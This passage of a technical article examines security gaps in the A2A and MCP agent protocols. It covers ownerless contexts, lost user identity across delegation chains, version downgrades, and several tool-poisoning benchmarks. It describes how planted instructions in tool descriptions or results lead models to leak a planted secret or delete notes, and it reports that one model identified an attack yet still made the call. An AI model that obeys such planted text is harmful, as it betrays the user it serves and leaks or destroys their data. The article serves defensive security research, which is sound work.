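Five rounds of searching produced 17 candidates, and the tool rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

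The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, F1 reaches 84.6% only if recall is 100%. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's gaps, so that score is not very informative. The state machine may well be incomplete too. On 14 other protocols with known state machines, the tool recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, and it would miss any flaw in a missing transition.

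Building the machine helped. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine, all ruled out by existing rules or other problems. A newer model might do better without the machine.

These are the 11 confirmed gaps:

| Stage | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nothing verifies the skills that an agent claims |
| Discovery | The rules for signed cards don't settle which signing keys to trust |
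| Starting a task | A conversation has no owner |
| Running a task | Updates can keep flowing to a client that has lost its access |
| Running a task | Nothing protects the pieces of a long output from alteration |
| Running a task | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it |
| Running a task | Nobody verifies the address that receives an agent's notifications |
| Pausing a task | A request for authorization can lead to more access than intended |
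| Pausing a task | The user's identity gets lost along a delegation chain |
| Pausing a task | Agents can delegate in a circle and wait for one another forever |
| Pausing a task | A paused task has no time limit |

The last two matter less because they would stall work without revealing anything, and any developer can add a time limit without help from the specification. Lotfi and colleagues consider the missing owner and the lost identity the most severe.

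### A conversation that belongs to nobody

A2A lets an agent remember earlier work by grouping related tasks into a context. If the translation agency's agent keeps one context for all the office manager's reminder letters, that context will accumulate customers' names, her preferred wording and things she has approved.

A2A ties each task to the client that created it, and the agent has to check permissions before it lets anyone access the task. The specification has no matching rule for contexts. A client may start a new task in an existing context by supplying the context's identifier, and the agent doesn't have to check whose context it is. Another customer of the agency who had the identifier for the manager's conversation could therefore start a task inside it. The agent would answer using what it had learned from her, and the other customer's messages would become part of the history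 it uses for her next translation.

The stranger needs the identifier first, and a long random one is practically impossible to guess. But people rarely guard identifiers as carefully as passwords. MCP's Python SDK had a similar fault when its servers accepted a session identifier without checking who was using it. A patch was enough there because the fault was in the library. The agency's developers could add an ownership check to their own agent, since A2A leaves the content of authorization checks to them, but the manager's assistant can't find out whether they did.

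Lotfi and colleagues propose requiring the server to record who created each context and reject anyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. This looks easy to add, because servers already do the same for tasks.

### An approval request with no sender

The loss of the user's identity is harder to fix. A2A agents authenticate only to their immediate neighbours, and the messages don't carry a user's identity. This causes trouble when an agent far down the chain needs the user's approval.

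Suppose the freelancer's agent needs access to a paid terminology service. It pauses the task and reports that it needs authorization. The agency's agent relays this to the assistant, which relays it to the manager. The request carries no record of which agent needs the access or how many agents are in between. The manager sees what looks like a request from her own assistant, and the protocol gives her no way to find out otherwise. The terminology service can't check the request properly either, because A2A doesn't identify who started the chain.

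If she approves, the credential has to travel back down the same chain. A dishonest agent in the middle can keep it and reuse it later. A2A requires credentials to be protected on their way to the agent that asked for them, but the protocol never identifies that agent, so the sender can't restrict the credential to it.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest a signed record that names the original user and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that work only for a particular service and holder. OAuth already has standards for each part. But everyone has to take part. If the agency's agent drops the record, the freelancer's agent can't recreate it, however careful its developers are. This is a good argument for making the record part of the protocol instead of leaving it to each company.

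The researchers also built machine-checked models of three findings: the ownerless context, the lost identity and the unverified skills. In each model, the problem appeared with all of A2A's existing protections in place and disappeared once the researchers added their proposed rule. They reported the ownerless context and the lost identity to A2A's maintainers, with proposed fixes. According to the paper, the A2A Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification. The paper doesn't describe the response, so readers can't tell from it whether the committee accepts the findings or when a fix might arrive.

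### Whose rule did the protocol break?

Lotfi and colleagues counted only failures of goals that A2A sets for itself. In AgentRFC, published in March 2026, Zheng and Zhang started instead from 11 principles that they think every agent protocol should satisfy. One concerns delegation. If agent A passes powers to agent B, those powers must all be among the ones A was originally given:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

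The researchers wrote each principle as a condition on a mathematical model of a protocol. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of steps, within limits on the number of agents and messages, and reported any that broke the condition. They checked five protocols: MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. Across the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, they found 33 specification-level violations.

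"Violation" is a strong word for some of these. Zheng and Zhang sensibly label every property by its source. If the specification has a MUST, failing the check breaks the protocol. If it has a SHOULD, the failure is a hardening gap. If it has neither, the failure breaks only a rule that the researchers propose, and they suggest sending the maintainers a feature request instead of a bug report.

The researchers don't divide the 33 violations among these labels, so the paper doesn't show how many rest on their own principles. Two of the nine labelled properties it gives as examples come from a MUST, three from a SHOULD and four from the researchers alone.

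A larger follow-up from June makes a better count possible. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, report 35 findings in the same five protocols. They confirmed 12 of them in software, nine of which concern MCP and A2A:

| Basis of the finding | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| A MUST in the specification | 1 | 0 |
| A SHOULD or similar advice | 3 | 0 |
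| Only the researchers' own principles | 1 | 4 |

More than half of the nine therefore rest only on the researchers' principles. The only broken MUST is the rule that MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs, and it's debatable whether an SDK has to do that for them. The March paper's other example of a MUST was the duty to refuse unauthorized requests, but the software wasn't at fault there because the HTTP layer already refused them.

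A proposed principle can still point to a real problem. Most users would probably expect A2A to have the delegation rule already. Other principles are more doubtful. Zheng and Zhang want credentials revoked whenever a session closes, and the model checker found an MCP session that closed while its credential stayed valid. But people often want a login to outlast one session so that they don't have to approve the same access every morning. MCP has since abolished sessions, so this principle no longer applies to it.

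The results also depend on which documents the researchers read. In March they described ANP as a white paper with vague rules and used it as their example of extreme underspecification. In June they credited it with the strongest built-in mechanisms of the five protocols, including verified identities and end-to-end encryption. The papers also expand the abbreviation differently, as Agent Negotiation Protocol and Agent Network Protocol. The March paper's table comparing ANP with MCP is probably best ignored.

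For the March paper, Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on live SDKs for two protocols and on official reference servers. They reported that the tests confirmed violations, but didn't say how many tests failed. They also withheld the specific faults and the full sequences of steps until the affected developers had time to respond. The June paper summarises 80 tests by target and describes three of the sequences. Some of its tests are inspections of source code, which can show that an SDK has no function for revoking a credential, but not that anyone could exploit its absence.

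### When protocols meet

In the March paper, Zheng and Zhang also connected pairs of protocols through a bridge, which is any program that carries information from one protocol to the other. The manager's assistant is a bridge because it reads invoices through MCP and writes to the agency through A2A. Twenty of the 21 checks on five such combinations failed. Chained tool servers, where one MCP server gets its results from another, failed all five of their checks.

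In the follow-up, 30 of 43 checks across eight protocol combinations failed, including seven of the nine for MCP joined to A2A. Zheng and colleagues describe a sequence in which a tool result containing hostile text reaches the bridge between the two protocols. The bridge then causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol requires a complete record of what happened, because the bridge lies outside both.

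Other combinations fail because the protocols handle consent differently. One may require approval for an operation when the other doesn't, so sending it through the second protocol bypasses the approval step. Verifying identities doesn't solve this, because when ANP passes a message to MCP, the recipient may know exactly which agent sent it and still have no assurance that the contents are safe.

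Twelve of the 43 checks were controls that a well-behaved bridge was meant to satisfy, for example by not inventing a login. Including more or fewer of these controls would have changed the 70% failure rate without making any protocol safer or more dangerous. A failed check also means only that the specifications permit a bad bridge, so a cautious developer can still write a good one.

The evidence is strongest for chained MCP servers, because the team reproduced four failures in running software. The paper studies the combination of MCP and A2A, which matters most to the office manager, only as a model.

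It's hard to know where to report such a failure. Suppose text on a web page leads an agent to read a private file through one MCP server and send it out through another. The maintainers of each server can correctly reply that their program did what the agent asked. Zheng and colleagues checked who is responsible for each safeguard in four of the protocols and identified 32 gaps. In 18, the specification assigns the duty to somebody but the SDK provides no way to carry it out. For the bridges, no protocol assigns the duty to anyone.

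The natural candidate in the manager's case is her assistant's developer, since MCP already makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. But neither MCP nor A2A contains the rule this developer would need, which is that text in an invoice can't authorize a message to the translation agency.

### Five versions of MCP's login rules

Even where MCP has a suitable rule, two programs may follow versions from before and after it appeared. The login rules have changed with every release:

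| Version | Main changes to login |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login framework |
| March 2025 | An optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens for a named MCP server |
| November 2025 | New ways to find a login service, register a client and request extra permissions |
| July 2026 | Checks on who sent the login reply, and separate credentials for each authorization server |

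The framework that Model Context Protocol (2025) added in March 2025 was a large step, but it gave MCP servers an awkward role. In the project's login diagram, the server that offered the tools also logged the user in and issued the token. The server was supposed to publish the addresses of its login pages, and if it didn't, clients used standard addresses.

Under the June version, MCP servers no longer issue tokens or handle logins, because a dedicated authorization server does both, according to the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025). Clients find that server through a document the MCP server publishes. Descope, a login company, notes that the standard fallback addresses were removed. Clients also had to start naming the MCP server for which they wanted a token, which Model Context Protocol said at the time was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

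November's changes were mostly meant to make logins work in more places. A client could find login services through OpenID Connect and request more permissions when needed. It could also identify itself with a document at a fixed web address, a recommended way to register under Model Context Protocol.

The July 2026 version then added the issuer check and the rule on separate credentials. A client must also register again if the MCP server switches authorization servers.

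An accounting server from April 2025 that logs in its own users could have followed all the rules at the time. A client written strictly for the June version would look for a document that this server doesn't publish, and the login would fail, which is annoying but safe. The client's developer can avoid the failure by keeping the older login code, but then has to maintain two sets of rules in one program.

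### How up-to-date programs settle on old rules

The July 2026 version also changed how programs agree on which version to use. They used to settle this, along with the available features, in the opening handshake that this version removed. The session that followed was inconvenient for a company running ten copies of a server, because each client had to return to the same copy or all ten had to share their records. Now every request includes the version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

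Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls the handshake versions legacy and the new design modern. A server that doesn't support the version in a request must return an error listing the versions it does support, and the client should try again with one they share. Programs from either side of the change can't work together unless at least one of them supports both designs:

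| | Legacy server | Modern server | Server that supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy client** | Old rules | Fails | Old rules |
| **Modern client** | Fails | New rules | New rules |
| **Client that supports both** | Old rules | New rules | Depends on the client's settings |

Most companies will want servers that support both old and new clients. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that many organisations don't control every client and that their teams upgrade on different schedules. Version 4 of the FastMCP framework lets one server handle both kinds of client without changing the application's code. A Microsoft project on agent governance likewise decided to prefer the new version and keep the old handshake as a fallback.

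The table's last cell is surprising because the office manager's assistant and the accounting server could both run the latest TypeScript SDK and still communicate under the rules of November 2025. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* for the TypeScript SDK, a client uses the old handshake unless its developer chooses otherwise, and the SDK's standard HTTP server accepts old connections by default. According to the Python edition of *Protocol versions*, the client instead tries the new version first by default and falls back only if the server doesn't support it.

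The default is cautious because some servers that run on the user's computer shut down if they receive anything before a handshake, and others never answer, so the client waits until it times out. Some features, such as a server's ability to interrupt a tool call and show the user a form, also work only on an old connection. The new version has a replacement, but developers have to rewrite their code to use it.

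When a client and server settle on the old rules, gateways can lose the July protection, which requires a server to reject a request whose header and body name different tools. An old-style request doesn't have to carry that header, and the server doesn't have to compare the two. The developers of the accounting firm's gateway can refuse such requests, which shuts out old clients, or go back to reading the body themselves, with the risks that involves. If they let the requests through unread, the assistant could issue a refund that the firm meant to block, even though neither the client nor the server had broken a rule of the version they agreed on. This can happen under the default settings, without the attacker interference that TLS downgrades needed.

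Login checks work differently because the TypeScript SDK completes a login before it detects the server's protocol version. An up-to-date client can therefore still check who sent the login reply, even if the connection ends up under the old rules. The check can be missing when an old client connects to a new server. *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, an entry in the gateway vendor Zuplo's compatibility table, lists this release as following the November 2025 version and not checking the sender. The release didn't have to, because MCP added the requirement in July.

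A server that supports both versions will accept this client, and it can't make up for the missing check because it never receives the login reply. Each program follows the rules of its own version, but the manager is as exposed to a mix-up attack as she was before July. The check was still rare when it became mandatory. Three days after the release, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* listed that SDK as the only client in its table with the check. Until the maintainers fixed a separate flaw in September, versions of the SDK including this one could still send credentials to the wrong login service.

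A client can also keep using a protocol's old rules after the server supports the new ones. A client that supports both versions should remember which kind of server it found, and it may keep this record after a restart. MCP has the client test again if the remembered answer stops working, which happens at the first attempt if the server has upgraded and dropped the old version. But if the upgraded server supports both versions, the old handshake keeps succeeding, so the client has no reason to test again. The TypeScript documentation warns about this and advises developers to date these records and discard them after a while.

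In TypeScript, developers who want only the new rules can set a client to connect only to servers that offer the July version, and can set a server to reject old connections. Python has a similar client setting, but it treats the server as supporting the new version without sending a test message to check. According to MCP's compatibility rules, an old server might reject a new-style request, ignore it, or carry it out under the old rules. A developer who moves from TypeScript to Python could easily expect the Python setting to check the server's version, which it doesn't do.

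### Four hops at 90%

The longer the chain, the more programs have to get such things right. Suppose the manager's letter passes from her assistant to the agency's agent, then to the freelancer's agent and finally to a proofreading agent, and that each of the four must avoid handing on more power than it received. If each one enforces this rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all four do is

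0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

So the guarantee holds along the whole chain only about two times in three. In general, if each of *n* hops enforces a rule with probability *p*, the chain does so with probability *pⁿ*:

| Enforcement at each hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

For a four-hop chain to enforce the delegation rule 90% of the time, each hop would have to enforce it about 97.4% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, because A2A doesn't contain this rule and nobody has measured how often real agents enforce it.

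The assumption of independence is the weakest part. It means that knowing how one agent behaves wouldn't help predict how another does, which is unlikely if both use the same SDK. The two most popular MCP libraries, for TypeScript and Python, have each passed a billion total downloads, according to Model Context Protocol. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so downloads overstate the number of products, but a great many products must share the same code.

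In the extreme case, all four agents use the same version of one SDK, and the rule depends entirely on that SDK. There is a 90% chance that the SDK enforces the rule, so the whole chain also has a 90% chance, compared with 66% for independent agents. But if the SDK doesn't enforce it, all four agents fail together. The probability of that is one in ten, compared with 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, for independent agents.

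Suppose each of the four agents checks the letter for bank details, and any one of them can stop it. If each agent catches the problem 90% of the time, four independent agents would catch it 99.99% of the time, but four copies of the same code would still catch it only 90% of the time. Sharing an SDK therefore helps when every hop must enforce a rule, but hurts when a company relies on a second check to catch what the first one missed.

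Real chains fall somewhere in between. Four hops that each enforce a rule 90% of the time will all enforce it between 60% and 90% of the time, however their failures are related. The figure is 60% if no two hops ever fail at the same time, because their 10% risks then add up to 40%.

Configuration makes agents built on the same SDK less alike. For instance, the TypeScript SDK's new token check is off by default, so some servers built on it will enforce the rule and others won't.

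Using four different SDKs does not guarantee independence either, because they all implement the same specification, A2A, which has no rule on delegated powers. Protection along the chain therefore depends on whether each of the four groups of developers added its own rule.

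## Can a guarantee hold when a language model does part of the work?

When an OAuth provider compares two redirect URIs, the result depends only on the URIs and the code. Agent protocols also deliver text to a language model, whose reaction is much harder to predict. A valid tool description can still contain planted instructions, an attack that researchers call tool poisoning.

Code can fully comply with MCP's rule against trusting a tool's annotations (labels such as "read-only") by ignoring them. But it has to pass the tool's description to the model, which needs it to pick a tool. The host can tell the model to treat the description only as information, but compliance then depends partly on the model.

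In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out that a server's text reaches the model in three places: the tool's description, the descriptions of its arguments, and its results. They read the code of 11 agent frameworks (libraries for building AI applications) and found that none inspected tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

### Same protocol, different models

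The first large measurement was *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, a model saw one poisoned description among the server's genuine tools and received an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model responded by calling a genuine tool to carry out the poisoned instructions. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attributed to these models following instructions better.

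That pattern had broken down by July 2026, when Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. They repeated everything in 12 setups, consisting of the 11 frameworks and a direct connection to the model, for 9,720 combinations. Each setup had a genuine server, a malicious one and a planted fake secret, and a separate program recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that gave a result, but the models differed enormously:

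| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten combinations, but in four of them it identified the text as an attack and still made the call.

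"Succeeded" mostly means the model obeyed. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 255 of the 2,113 successes, and in another 487, the server received a request that didn't contain the secret. Most of the rest were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which in this test only recorded the call and forwarded nothing.

DeepSeek-R1's low rate also calls for some caution, because a model with the same name scored above 60% in MCPTox, although the attacks were different. The newer study didn't measure how well each model did its job without poisoning, so a model that seldom manages to call a tool would look very safe.

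### Attacks that the model never sees

A third benchmark gives much higher figures, partly because it counts attacks that no model could resist. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the surrounding software fixed and ran 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, for 3,375 trials. Attacks succeeded in 44.3% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7, the lowest rate, and 81.6% on Grok 4.3, the highest. But one of the 25 attack types redirects the connection without any sign of this in the model's input, and it worked every time on every model, as did the attacks on a faulty client. These results are relevant to the security of the whole system, but they don't measure how well a model resists attacks.

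The results for single attack types are more useful. An instruction in a file that the model read worked in none of the 15 trials on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, and in all 15 on GPT-5.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.3. But GPT-5.5 resisted every trial of what the benchmark calls tool poisoning, in which a tool returns made-up results of a security check. A single robustness score would not show which of these attacks GPT-5.5 resists.

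### How much does the host matter?

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons that had little to do with defending against poisoned text:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, because the part of it that runs tools rarely completed the call the attacker wanted.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused a genuine tool's name.
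- smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of program code, which may bypass safety training based on the usual format.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that, apart from such accidents, all the resistance they saw came from the models. That's broadly right for the averages, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups, so a developer who chose that model would have good reason to care about the framework.

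A smaller experiment found the same pattern in the averages. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a harmless server that stored notes and planted an instruction to delete a note the user wanted to keep. They tested five inexpensive models with four SDKs, running each model 240 times. Unwanted deletions ranged from none for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 215 for GPT-4o-mini. Without DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each SDK also had 240 runs, and the totals ranged only from 105 to 126.

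Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, reach the opposite conclusion, that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. In November 2025 they tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven hosts:

| Host | Model | User's view of a call's inputs | Blocked | Partly worked | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
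| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | High | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Low | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Low | 0 | 0 | 4 |

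The table doesn't really support the paper's conclusion. The three hosts that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 have identical totals, and the two hosts where an attack fully worked used more than one model. Cursor's poor result may come from Cursor, the models it picked, or both. Many of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused, so the same host might do worse with another model.

The comparison is better evidence about what users can see. Cline and Claude Code showed tool descriptions on a settings page during setup but not when the assistant used the tool. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in their approval prompts, but users had to scroll sideways to read long inputs and could easily miss stolen data in them. None of the seven hosts scanned descriptions systematically, though two did some checking.

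### Who asks before a deletion?

An approval prompt can stop a bad call even after the model has been misled, but MCP only recommends one. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts and SDKs. Seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, require approval before ordinary tool calls. Codex CLI decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to another language model. The other 32 (all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 finished applications) have no approval step unless somebody adds one.

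AI agents did the tracing, but a second agent from another vendor agreed on all 20 hosts it checked, and live tests matched the findings on approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), a broader survey, found much the same, with an approval step that blocks the call in 37.2% of the applications examined. Commercial products seem to do better. Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, for which they had to rely on documentation. These seven accounted for almost none of the unapproved calls.

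Some hosts that do ask for approval make exceptions based on how the server labels its own tools. VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, and Codex CLI skips it for certain combinations of labels. Model Context Protocol defines these labels as hints and doesn't guarantee that they describe a tool accurately, so a false label can remove a prompt the manager needs. A missing label is safe because the default values describe a tool as destructive and not read-only.

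Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools on servers in MCP's official registry have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). Some of the others only require a confirmation flag, which the model can set itself. When the planted instruction didn't mention the flag, the models still set it in 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

If every host asked for approval before running any tool not labelled safe, the share of application and destructive tool combinations in which the tool runs unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. That figure covers only tools that an automated search flagged as possibly destructive, and including the ones the search missed would raise the figure. Users would also see prompts in 82.6% of the combinations where a flagged tool turned out to be harmless, up from 32.5%. A manager who must approve that many harmless calls will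 probably stop reading the prompts.

The developers don't agree on who should deal with poisoned text. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The response for MCP's SDK was that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain's maintainers said their library should pass on information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said they expect users to connect only servers they trust. Each position is defensible for a library, but most of the hosts that are supposed to review tool calls don't do so by default.

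### What a failure rate can establish

Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the study, and it followed about one poisoned instruction in 250. If the accounting server accepted forbidden tokens at that rate, its developers would call that a bug and fix it. A conformance test of a model can only measure its failure rate under the conditions of the test.

One condition is the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, ten would have been enough to pass that figure:

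1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

So the attempts weren't independent. Some situations presumably resist nearly every attempt while others fail after a few, and nobody can calculate the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate. OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat, and 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent processes.

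The scoring method also affects the measured success rate. On the same six attacks, Birhan and colleagues measured a rate of 76.7% with fixed checks on the record of events and 83.3% with a language model as judge.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no unwanted deletions in 240 runs, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 80. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.2%. The runs also used only four styles of planted instruction, and a real attacker would try others.

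Test results can change even when the protocol software stays the same. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice and got overall rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but 6.5% of the individual combinations had a different outcome. A suite that required every test to pass could therefore fail an unchanged product one day and pass it the next. Eight of the 18 model names they used had no date, so a provider could put an updated model behind the same name. A host's developers would have to repeat the test after each update, and they may not hear about every update.

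### Permissions that don't depend on the model

The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, and to check its requests in code it can't influence. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a design in which a gateway establishes who is calling and whether the user approved the request. The service behind the gateway then checks that the caller currently has permission for that action on that resource. Each approval is tied to a digest of the exact request, expires, and works only once. If someone withdraws the caller's permission after the user approves the request, the request fails.

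This can give the manager guarantees. If the accounting server gives her assistant read-only access and enforces that limit properly, text in an invoice cannot make the assistant issue a refund. Live tests by Yao and colleagues show the same principle on the host's side. Cancelling the approval prompt in Codex CLI or Crush, another coding agent, prevented the deletion, and Codex CLI refused to delete anything when nobody was present to approve it.

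Such checks are also much easier to test. A tester can replace the model with a short script that always attempts the forbidden call, then run an ordinary negative test that either passes or fails. A model update doesn't affect the result, because the test already assumes the worst possible model.

Filtering the text before the model reads it offers less protection, even though it also happens outside the model. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple pattern scanner for tool descriptions caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned another tool by name, as helpful descriptions often do.

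Permissions don't check whether an allowed action is the one the user wanted, so they wouldn't stop a malicious sentence in an invoice from changing what the assistant writes to the translation agency. With an approval prompt, the manager might catch the change, but only if she reads the whole letter. Permissions also wouldn't stop the assistant from giving her a wrong total, since it can do that without making a forbidden call.

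The design in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* goes somewhat further by labelling data and checking the labels when a program explicitly transfers it. These checks could stop the assistant from forwarding a confidential file, but they are harder to apply once the model has read the file and written something new, because the new text doesn't show where each fact came from. The strictest rule would block every message to outsiders after the assistant has read anything confidential, but that would block the reminder letter too.

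## What has made implementations safer?

A permission check outside the language model protects the office manager only if its code is correct. Most developers of MCP software take much of that code from an SDK, so improving a few SDKs may be the easiest way to improve many products.

### One library, many products

In November 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 235 million downloads of MCP's Python SDK in a month. An older, undated dashboard, *All Repositories*, lists 191 million monthly downloads for the Python SDK, 143 million for TypeScript and 0.7 million for C#. A fix to the Python and TypeScript SDKs therefore reaches most of the people who use these three.

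The history of TLS suggests that implementations are safer when they share a popular library. The exploitable flaws that Maehren and colleagues found in 2022 were all in less popular libraries. Popular libraries attract more researchers, though OpenSSL's users were exposed to FREAK and other attacks before it became safer.

A flaw in an SDK reaches as many implementations as a fix does. Ecosyste.ms lists ten security advisories for the Python SDK, including one about servers that accepted tokens meant for a different service and another about clients that could cancel each other's tasks. The list is probably incomplete, since it doesn't seem to include the flaw that let malicious servers collect login credentials.

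Fixes also help only when somebody installs them. Version 2 of the Python SDK is a major rework that breaks older code, so PyPI's *MCP Python SDK* page advises developers to stay on version 1, which still receives security patches, until they are ready to upgrade. This is sensible, but it gives maintainers who were already busy two versions to look after. On the day of the dashboard's snapshot, 105 proposed changes to the Python SDK had waited more than a day for a first review. No top-priority problem had been open for more than a week, but 50 at the next priority level had been open for over 90 days.

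### Do separate programs fail separately?

The TypeScript and Python SDKs had the same token flaw, although they are separate programs in different languages. This matters to any company that runs two libraries so that one can catch the other's mistakes, as GitHub did with SAML, because the second library helps most if the two fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and first had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

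The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are their individual failure rates, independence predicts how often at least two should fail on the same case:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇) is the chance that none of the 27 programs fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula predicts about 127 shared failures in a million cases. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed together. Two programs from different universities failed together 325 times, while independence predicts about two.

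About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Several forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought different people made similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, not because of the specification.

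The experiment covered one small problem, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson never claimed that extra versions are useless. In their data, each case had at least 19 of the 27 programs giving the right answer, so a majority vote would always have been correct.

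But the test cases were random, whereas an attacker chooses the input. Two SAML libraries that share an obscure fault may agree on millions of ordinary logins and still both accept the same forged one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates.

People used to object to the cost of writing several versions, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the idea. Two programs from the same language model would probably share even more mistakes than two students' programs did. For agent protocols, a second implementation seems most useful as a test. Developers can run both implementations on the same messages and investigate every disagreement, as Brubaker and colleagues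 did with certificates.

### How far the proofs reach

The OAuth proof covered a model of the protocol, but developers can also prove properties of the code itself. *Project Everest* (2025) is a retrospective by a team that set out in 2016 to replace the software behind secure websites with verified code. Microsoft Research led the work with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The developers wrote most of their code in F*, a language in which programmers also state what each function must do. A tool breaks these statements into small claims, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. Another tool then translates the program into ordinary C.

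The project eventually had around 622,000 obligations, but it didn't reach all of its goals:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms | Proof that the code computes what the specification defines |
| Parsing of binary messages | Tools that generate proved parsers |
| TLS record layer, which encrypts data after the handshake | Proof for TLS 1.2 and 1.3 |
| TLS handshake | Working code and a proof of the design on paper, but no finished proof of the code |
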